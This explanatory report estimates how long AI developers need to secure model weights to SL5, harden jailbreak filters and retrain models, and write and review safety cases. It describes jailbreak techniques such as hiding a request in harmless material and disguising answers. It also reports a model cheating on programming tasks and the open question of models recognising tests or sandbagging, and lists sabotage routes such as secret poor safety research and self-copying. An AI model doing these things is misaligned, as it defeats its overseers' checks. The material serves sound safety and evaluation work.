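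Vetting staff is also slow, and a company that needs hundreds of cleared engineers within weeks can't speed it up by spending more on computers. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and investigators interview candidates for the two highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels, as well as their references. Only people cleared to the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and a second authorised person must always be present. Keeping two such people in one area around the clock takes at least nine full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays or illness.

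Private companies also lack the government's access to records and its legal powers. California and Illinois restrict how employers may monitor staff, and frontier developers employ many people who are not US citizens. Thiergart considers the official clearance process too slow for the industry to use in its current form. Nevo thinks better screening may require changes to employment law, and cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent. Developers would not control when such legal changes happen.

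The fifth slow item is the isolated network, because the developer has to reorganize how its staff work. Under the draft standard, the weights stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Researchers can't type experimental code into an enclave, because all code there must first be tested and cryptographically signed. Any transfer too large for the capped outgoing line travels on encrypted disks.

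This would be especially awkward for a training run spread over several sites. Sites that normally combined their results every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest combining them once a day instead, by carrying disks between buildings. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. A developer would then have to fit its largest training run into one secure data centre, which would be harder to build.

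### Where the estimates agree and conflict

Most of the slow items can proceed in parallel, so the slowest chain of work determines the total. Suppose the preparation takes P years and the final activation takes A, and the developer started preparing s years before it decided that it needed SL5. The time from that decision to a working system is then

L = max(P − s, 0) + A

If P is four and a half years and A is six months, a developer that has prepared nothing needs five years, one that began preparing four years earlier needs one year, and one that has finished preparing needs six months. The three best-known figures can therefore all describe the same project at different stages. These values are only illustrative, but they show why it is a mistake to quote the Task Force's six months for a company that has not done the preparation.

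The target dates are also closer together than the durations. Five years from RAND's report is 2029, the Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's programme would have ended in 2027 or 2028 if it had started when he proposed it. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Nevo led the RAND study and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from that study.

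Dean's 12 months are harder to reconcile with the rest. He starts from SL3, and apart from China's early centralisation, his scenario doesn't include several years of work on special buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues say these cannot be retrofitted at short notice. Superhuman AI could speed up some of the work, such as finding flaws in software, rewriting code and monitoring staff. It would help less with chips already in production or buildings that need new walls. A government could also requisition secure facilities, skip normal procurement and accept large losses in productivity. With those powers, 12 months seems possible for one small site that only runs a finished model, like Nevo's pilots, which he says could double as emergency facilities. It seems too short to upgrade all the sites where a frontier developer trains and uses its best models.

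RAND and the Task Force also disagree about what the finished system has to do. RAND wanted developers to be able to serve customers at SL5, and said this would need more research. The network in the Task Force's draft has no publicly accessible components. Thiergart and colleagues justify this by describing a company whose best model is worth more doing AI research in-house than answering customers. This design makes the technical problem considerably easier, but a company that depends on selling access to its best model would have to withdraw its main product as part of a six-month plan, which makes the decision to activate SL5 much harder.

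The other real disagreement is about the role of government. RAND expected developers to need government help. Thiergart and colleagues describe the closest approximation they think private companies can manage, and leave open whether private vetting is good enough. If it isn't, a developer may need a classified contract or a new law before it can finish. Six months would then be very optimistic unless the developer had arranged this in advance.

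As of December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly shown that it has completed the slow parts. Even the written standards are recent. The July agenda for a workshop on AI data centres from NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's AI standards centre. A company that decided today to protect its whole operation at SL5 would probably need several years. The Institute for Security and Technology thought developers would likely cross their thresholds for automated AI research before SL5 existed if they stayed on the default path. This has now happened with Anthropic's threshold, which covers dramatically accelerated as well as fully automated research.

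### Whether one company can do it alone

People often confuse the claim that a private company lacks the means to reach SL5 with the claim that a company that tried would lose to its competitors.

The first claim is largely about resources and legal powers that only states have. Companies can't search intelligence files on job applicants, use classified protections against tampering, or lawfully attack their own suppliers the way a foreign spy agency would. Thiergart distinguished the levels on this basis, saying that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires industry and government to build a solution together.

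The second claim is about incentives. Nevo points out that a developer suffers only part of the damage when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected. Strong security, meanwhile, immediately costs the company money and slows its research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also warns that state-proof security would slow research a lot, including safety research.

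Anthropic relied on the second claim when it revised its policy in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The new one made security at about SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, because Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. Anthropic also suggested that under a credible industry-wide safety regime, each party would have fewer attackers to stop, because the parties would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

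Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that if the best-resourced states made model weights a top target, the measures needed to protect them would be "extreme". He thought these measures were incompatible with fast AI development in any near term, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. He also argued that unreachable goals do harm inside a company. Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. He questioned whether very high security for weights is always a better use of effort than weaker protection against a wider range of threats.

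Karnofsky's point about incentives inside the company is persuasive. His use of RAND is less persuasive, because the sentence he quotes concerns SL5, while the standard that Anthropic moved to the industry list was roughly SL4. For SL4, he has to argue from cost and competition. Those are serious considerations, but a company with enough money and time might reach SL4 if it were willing to accept slower progress.

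Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the competitive problem is real and think it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company would break. But if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, they think the company should be pressing harder for regulation than it is. They also suggest promises that don't depend on reaching a particular level, such as minimum staffing or a minimum budget for its safety goals. They welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match any competitor that adopts more effective protections at comparable cost. Under that rule, one developer that reached SL4 at a tolerable cost would put pressure on Anthropic to follow.

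Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were often harsher. Some said Anthropic employees had described the old policy to them as binding, and people had made career decisions because of it. Others accepted that companies can't do this alone but wanted Anthropic to say so loudly and often, since a leading developer can influence political support. One replied that Anthropic was already doing much of this by publishing its risks and setting out what the whole industry would need to do.

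Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow than practices nobody has tried. If every developer waits for a rule before building SL4, and lawmakers wait for a developer to show that SL4 is workable, neither will act. A company could help break this deadlock by showing that the measures work on one system, without promising to protect everything at that level.

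The argument is also no reason for a company to put off the slow work. A developer can ask a chip maker for better protections, choose a suitable site and design a vetting process without a treaty or a new law. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to deploy them yet. That is probably a little optimistic, since the same engineers could be doing other things, but it would slow progress far less than working under SL5 rules every day. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed to the Task Force's draft, so the companies know the early steps.

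### Whether anyone can withstand the strongest states

All of these timelines assume that SL5 is achievable. Some of RAND's experts doubted that it is, while others thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone. A developer might need only a year or two if the SL3 measures are enough, but will never reach SL5 if the doubters are right. Disagreement about which measures are enough therefore widens the range of estimates more than any disagreement about how long they take to build.

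Past breaches support the sceptics. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches, and several of these had invested heavily in security. It also found that attackers can reach networks with no outside connection. Leading states use techniques that the public may not learn about for years, so defenders can't test against them. Model weights are also harder to guard than a document in a safe, because thousands of chips have to read them continually for the model to be useful.

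RAND's definition makes some allowance for this, since an SL5 system only has to be one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Partial success is also valuable, because even the most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so a defence that forces them to use one will deter many attempts. Thiergart likewise thinks developers can at least make attacks much more expensive.

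Making theft harder deters attackers less as the models become more valuable. Thiergart expects models that can automate AI research to be among the most valuable resources on earth, and a state that agreed would readily use one of its few top-priority operations to steal them. The defender may then only be able to delay the theft. Dean's version of SL5 requires a system to stop attempts lasting up to two months, whereas RAND's top class of attacker can keep working for years. A delay of a few months can be enough to preserve a commercial lead, because newer models soon overtake the stolen one. The delay is much less useful if the stolen model can help someone build a biological weapon, because it will still be able to do so years later.

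## How long it takes to change a model's safeguards

Safeguards have to stop people from misusing a model through the developer's own service, because guarding the weights can't prevent that. How long it takes to strengthen safeguards depends on what the developer has to change.

The quickest changes are to the system around the model. A developer can filter questions and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, restrict who may use the model, or send risky requests to a weaker model. It takes longer to train the finished model further, for example to refuse more kinds of request. Changing what the model learned in pretraining takes longest because it requires a new model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model picks up knowledge and skills from an enormous body of text.

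### Filters around the model

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, AI models that detect and block dangerous exchanges. They are designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Anthropic worries less about a single leaked answer, because it expects a novice building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

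*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a filter. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. A model without safeguards then generates questions and answers of both kinds, and software creates variants by translating them, rephrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Staff train the filter on this data, plus plenty of harmless material so that it doesn't block too much. The filter that reads the model's answers scores them as they are generated and can stop one partway through. To cover a new danger, staff rewrite the constitution and generate new data.

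Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that training an updated filter against a new attack takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours. Deploying the new filter could add days.

Testing a filter against skilled attackers takes far longer. For the first prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break it, with up to $15,000 on offer, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. The testers also found a fault outside the filter that let the system keep sending text briefly after the filter had flagged it.

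A revised version of Anthropic's filters increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without filters. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week in February 2025. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a true universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people passed at least the first question. Participants had an easier job than a real attacker because an automatic grader told them how they were doing and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

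Public records give only rough dates for the development. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its teams were already building the safeguards and that the plan included filters on both questions and answers. The paper came out in January 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the company decided to protect its next top model this way even if tests had not yet shown the need. The filters went live with Claude Opus 4 on May 22, at first only against biological weapons. Deployment came less than four months after the paper and at least seven months after the work began.

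Anthropic also released different filters from the ones that outsiders had attacked for thousands of hours. The released filters were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. In its own tests on a set of successful attacks saved from earlier testing, the release version blocked 98.3%, while the prototype that had survived the two-month trial blocked 93.1%. Those tests covered only known attacks, though, and the main risk to a new filter comes from unknown ones. A developer can save months by relying on tests of an earlier filter, but it then knows less about the one it has deployed.

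### When a filter needs a new design

Anthropic expected to fix many vulnerabilities in one to ten days by adjusting its filters, and to need weeks or months to respond to attacks that revealed a fundamental flaw. It soon had to deal with such a flaw.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the older system, where one filter checked the user's question and another checked the model's answer, but neither had access to both. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material so that the first filter missed it, or get the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the question. More training examples would teach the answer filter to recognise particular disguises, but it would need the question to recognise the rest.

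The researchers replaced the separate question and answer filters with a single filter that reads the question and follows the answer as the model writes it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a lighter filter in front, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the lighter filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no compute.

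| System | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious weakness here means an attack that drew out answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final system's score is based on a single serious weakness found in about 1,736 hours of testing. If that system were as easy to break as the older one, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still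 have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of early 2025. But the older system in its own comparison already had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the redesign.

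Anthropic measured the final system on real traffic in December 2025, seven months after the first filters went live, and published the results in January. It ran the new filters in the background for a month to see what they would have blocked. Such a test is worth running, but developers can't speed up the collection of a month of real traffic.

OpenAI had used two tiers before this, with a fast filter that checks whether an exchange concerns biology and a second model, which needs more computation, that examines only the exchanges that do. OpenAI put a monitor for biological and chemical threats on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May. In June, OpenAI announced that it expected coming models to reach its High threshold in biology. On July 17 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses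 the web and operates a computer for its user. This was the first system OpenAI treated as High. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's first release at High therefore came three months after its first public monitor for these dangers, and work on the monitor must have started earlier. Both companies spent the months before a release mostly on extending and testing existing safeguards. Ordinary software faults can be much quicker to fix. When the US government's AI standards centre reported two security holes in ChatGPT agent that July, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

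### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Restricting access to a model is the fastest safeguard, since it needs little more than a decision and a list of customers. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software, and did not release the model generally.

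Anthropic said it would make models of this class generally available once it had better safeguards, which it would first try on a less dangerous model. It released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone 63 days later, on June 9.

Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before April 7, so those 63 days don't cover all the time it took to build them. It had already spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to find software flaws, so it knew of the danger by March at the latest. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates the release of Opus 4.7 to April 16, nine days after the announcement. Anthropic described that model as the first test of the new safeguards, which detected and blocked high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic is very unlikely to have built and tested them in nine days. They were still fairly new, since Opus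 4.6, the previous model in the series, had no filters that blocked cyber requests.

Anthropic's work on data retention also began before the announcement. On March 29 it finished an internal report about how keeping customers' data for longer could improve its safeguards, and by May 5 it had a major project under way to change its practices for certain future models. With Fable 5 it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' traffic, so that its staff can spot attacks spread over many requests. The requirement took effect ten weeks after the report was finished, and this kind of change depends more on privacy protections and customers' consent than on research.

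Much of the rest extended older work. Anthropic called the Fable 5 filters an extension of those it had run for some time. The new filters covered hacking more broadly, including the steps of an attack other than finding the flaw. The older filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, while the new ones caught most requests about biology and chemistry. The new filters also covered distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a filter caught a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5, and the user was told.

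This routing made a quick release much easier. Users whose harmless questions were caught by a filter still got an answer from a good but weaker model, so Anthropic could set its filters to catch far more than they needed to and refine them later. It admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards in biology to release Fable sooner. The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On August 7, two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic therefore had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests in June, but it took at least two more months to let biologists use the model normally.

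To speed up the work, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of researchers and engineers on the problem, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Moving staff this way would be harder if biology, hacking and the automation of AI research all needed new safeguards in the same month.

Before the launch, testers in an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in just over 1,000 hours, about a third of the time spent testing the 2025 prototype. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. The few people who got through all eight questions in the 2025 public challenge needed about 50 hours each on average, so 1,000 hours without a success is decent evidence that the safeguards would withstand attackers of that kind, but weak evidence that they would withstand a well-funded team working for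 months.

The case supports only the conclusion that a developer with a year's experience of running such filters, a weaker model ready to take over, and spare staff can extend its protection to new dangers and release a model about two months after publicly holding back a similar one. A developer starting from nothing would need longer. Anthropic might have needed less than two months, because Fable 5 was a new model and may not have been ready sooner. It never released Mythos Preview to the public, so the two months do not measure how long it took to make that model safe.

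Developers can reuse some of this work on later models. By October 2026 Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. Adapting a finished filter to the next model should take much less time than building the first one, although developers have to retrain probes, which read a model's internal activity, for each model.

### When a weakness counts as fixed

The first public problem with Fable 5's safeguards emerged within days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

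The eighteen days included a review with the government and Amazon, so the technical work may have been much quicker. Anthropic also argued that the fault was minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and the technique only let through probably harmless requests that the filters are meant to block as a precaution. The new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

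The patch blocked the reported technique, for practical purposes. It doesn't show that Anthropic had closed off other ways of getting the same help, and the company did not claim that it had. Anthropic said that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A filter trained on one technique and its close variants can help detect similar attacks, but an attacker who knows that the old method has stopped working will look for a different one.

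For its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic measured how well a filter trained on past attacks stops later ones. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack tests, trained the filter on artificial variations of the first half, and tested it on the second half. A few hours' work cut the attacks' success rate from 11% to 0.53%, although false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same tests, so the later attacks were probably similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the method helps less against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

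As with attempts to steal weights, a small chance of success adds up over many tries. If a filter stops 99% of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A developer that monitors accounts should notice someone who sets off the filter 99 times, so the fix depends on both the monitoring and the filter. Anthropic also said of the June patch that the rare answers that get through may lack the detail a cyberattacker would need.

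The redesign that Cunningham and colleagues describe is a better example of closing off a whole class of attack. No patch could give the old answer filter access to the question, so each new disguise needed its own fix until Anthropic redesigned the filter. That took months, compared with days for a patch. During those months a developer has to keep patching individual attacks, make the filter stricter and annoy its users, or withdraw the model.

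How long a model stays exposed to jailbreaks depends on how often new ones appear and how quickly the developer fixes them. If a new public jailbreak appears every T days on average and each takes F days to fix, the model is exposed for about F/T of the time. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. If each fix takes five days, that would require new jailbreaks to appear no more often than every 25 to 50 days. If AI tools help attackers find jailbreaks faster, the developer has to speed up its fixes by the same factor to keep exposure from rising.

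### Retraining a finished model

Filters don't change the model itself. To change how the model behaves, a developer has to train it further, which is often called post-training. The developer collects examples of the behaviour it wants, or sets up a way to reward that behaviour, uses these to train the model, and checks the new version before replacing the old one.

The training can be short. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it used 2.66 million chip-hours to pretrain its V3 model, released in December 2024, and about 5,000 for post-training. On its cluster of 2,048 chips, that comes to 54 days for pretraining and under three hours for post-training. Developers have since put much more computing into post-training. For its V3.2 model of December 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training computing budget of more than a tenth of that for pretraining, which would take the same cluster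 over five days. A developer that only wants to change a few kinds of refusal needs much less computing than one teaching a new model to be an assistant.

Changing a model's safeguards has sometimes taken far longer than the computing involved. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer and better behaved. This was the first full round of such work on a new kind of model, and OpenAI had much less experience then, so six months is too long an estimate for a limited change in 2026.

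Testing probably determines how long a change takes today. A badly trained filter can block the wrong requests, but it doesn't make the model itself worse. Retraining changes the same weights the model uses to write code and answer medical questions, so the developer has to check all of its abilities for damage. METR needs a week or two to measure general ability, and tests for specific dangers add to that. Including some preparation and a gradual release, a limited retraining should take a few weeks from the decision to completion. If the new version has problems, the developer can return to the old one much faster, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

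AI may shorten the time it takes to find a fix. Anthropic had Claude autonomously retrain models to correct ten categories of alignment failure, in which a model behaves contrary to its developer's intentions. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public benchmarks without reducing the models' abilities. A better score doesn't prove that the underlying problem is gone, so people still have to do the slower work of checking the result.

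Some changes fall between adding filters and fully retraining the model. For Fable 5, Anthropic wanted to limit how much the model helps people develop competing AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of its methods: altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs, or training a small set of additional weights while leaving most of the model unchanged. Anthropic can switch these on for selected requests, so a mistake does less damage than one in the main weights. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Unlike with its filters for hacking and biology, Anthropic doesn't tell users when it applies these methods, so outsiders are less likely to notice when they go wrong.

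Refusal training's vulnerability to jailbreaks is a more serious limit than its speed. In the early 2025 tests, Claude without filters refused only 14% of the jailbreaks, although Anthropic had trained it extensively to refuse harmful requests. The model still had the dangerous knowledge, and clever prompting could bring it out.

### Changing what a model learns

A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the dangerous material out of the model's training data. The developer has to decide what to leave out, build software that finds it among trillions of words, and test the filtering on small models. Then it has to pretrain a new model, post-train it, and run all the usual tests.

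How long this takes depends mainly on pretraining. DeepSeek's 54 days were for a model that was cheap by the standards of the leading companies. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. That would take 16,000 chips about 80 days without a break, but Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch. Epoch AI found that training runs of notable models had been growing longer by about 20% a year since 2010. In 2022 it argued that runs of more than 14 or 15 months make little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Two to six months is a reasonable range for a large run today, with several weeks or months of preparation and testing on either side.

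Filtering itself adds little to this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without text about dangerous biology. To filter the text, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms and had a small AI model judge them, which used less than 1% of the computing for the whole training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining.

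The improvement was smaller in an experiment at Anthropic the same year. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. The model knew little to begin with, so it's hard to tell how well filtering would work on a model that knows a lot.

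Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for its use at scale. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents so that less useful text was lost. In their largest models, filtering set back medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000. Their models, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, were still tiny compared with frontier models.

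Filtering training data may not solve the problems developers face now, for two reasons. Filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments could still use dangerous information when it was given to them, and a model that searches the web can find much of it. Filtering also works better on facts than on skills. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in programming and reasoning, and no developer will remove programming from its training data. Anthropic did experiment with holding back cyber skills while training Opus 4.7, but it also relied on filters on the released model.

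If a dangerous ability comes from pretraining, the developer can't easily remove it afterwards. The knowledge is spread across billions of weights that also serve other purposes, and later training mostly suppresses it in the model's output. Researchers have tried to remove knowledge of particular subjects from finished models, but a modest amount of further training tends to bring it back. Developers also usually won't repeat an expensive, months-long training run to change a small part of the data. Instead, they will make the correction in the next model they already planned to train.

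The wait then depends on when the developer discovers the flaw. Suppose it starts a large pretraining run every six months, each run takes three months, and post-training and testing take two more. It will have a new model without the flaw in five months if it discovers the flaw just before a run begins, but in eleven if it does so just after the data for that run is finalized. These figures are only illustrative, but on any schedule, a developer that finds a problem a week too late for one run has to wait for the next unless it is willing to stop and restart.

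Filters can cover the gap while the model runs on the developer's own machines, but not if somebody steals the weights.

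## How long it takes to build a credible safety case

A developer that has secured its model weights and strengthened its filters still has to show that the model is safe enough to use. The most thorough way is to write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers started much later, and Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews of them provide the most clearly dated record of how long the work takes them.

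### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective is the claim the developer must establish, such as that the risk is below a stated limit. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to prove it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims. The scope describes the setting in which the case holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Someone who did not write the case reviews it before it goes to decision-makers, such as the company's board or a regulator. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

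Buhl, Sett and colleagues work through an example of a model that anyone with a free online account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The developer claims that the model has less than about a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such a disaster even if it tries. The developer lists the ways a model could cause one, asks experts how much ability each would take, and tests whether the model falls short on all of them. The evidence includes the experts' reasoning, the test results and a report from outsiders who attacked the system. The tests also need a safety margin, because people keep finding better ways to prompt a model and connect it to tools. The margin in the example allows for a year of such improvements, plus some further training. Once the improvements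 use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

Nobody could confirm the one-in-ten-million figure by observation. If a system runs for n years without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n, so confirming the figure would take about 30 million years without a disaster. The case therefore depends on the argument, and the reviewer has to judge whether the list of dangers is complete and whether the experts set the limits correctly.

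System cards and risk reports, which developers already publish, are easy to confuse with safety cases. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its training, tests and scores, but the developer doesn't have to show that those scores add up to an acceptable risk. A risk report does reach a conclusion about risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, is close to a safety case in form. It rests on eight numbered claims, several of which have subclaims. The sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons are less formal, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

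The larger difference is that a safety case is supposed to help developers decide whether to deploy a system, whereas Anthropic published its August report two months after releasing the models at the centre of public attention. A report published that late can't inform the release, though it can change how a company uses a model or builds the next one.

### Writing, testing and waiting for methods

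Three kinds of work determine how long a safety case takes. Someone has to write the argument and revise it after review. Staff and outsiders have to gather evidence using existing methods, such as running capability tests or checking whether monitors detect bad behaviour. If nobody knows how to test one of the claims, someone also has to develop a new method before the case can be finished.

A company can hire more people to write and test, but it can't reliably schedule a research result. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a UK AI Security Institute post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that nobody can write "full and correct safety cases" because nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. The open problems they list include how to state the main claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far test results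 generalise. They also ask whether future models might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test.

A developer can write a partial case in the meantime. It is credible if an independent reviewer finds that the evidence supports its conclusion.

### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first time that a model developer had made something like a safety case, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own policy. It covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, and its successor, Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

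Anthropic considered nine routes to catastrophe, including a model that secretly does poor safety research and one that copies itself outside the company. It made three general claims against all nine: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

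METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on August 20, 90 days after the release of Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the argument needed, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's count of significant problems fell from six to three during the review, and its count of minor ones fell from 17 to nine. METR agreed that the risk was very low and found the evidence rigorous enough to support that conclusion. Anthropic published the report with METR's review on October 28, 159 days after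 the model's release.

The next report went much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and gave METR a draft six days later. METR asked more than two dozen questions and returned a draft review on February 25. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on March 12, five weeks after the model's release. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but thought several supporting claims were weak.

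One of the two main objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals largely by putting the model in artificial scenarios, but had not studied in depth how often the model recognised them as tests or how that changed its behaviour. METR also knew that Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, which the assessment had missed.

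METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR did not know how much pressure the follow-up had put on them. It also admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

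Anthropic's first full risk report followed on February 24. METR reviewed the section on automated research as it stood on April 27. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again used a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

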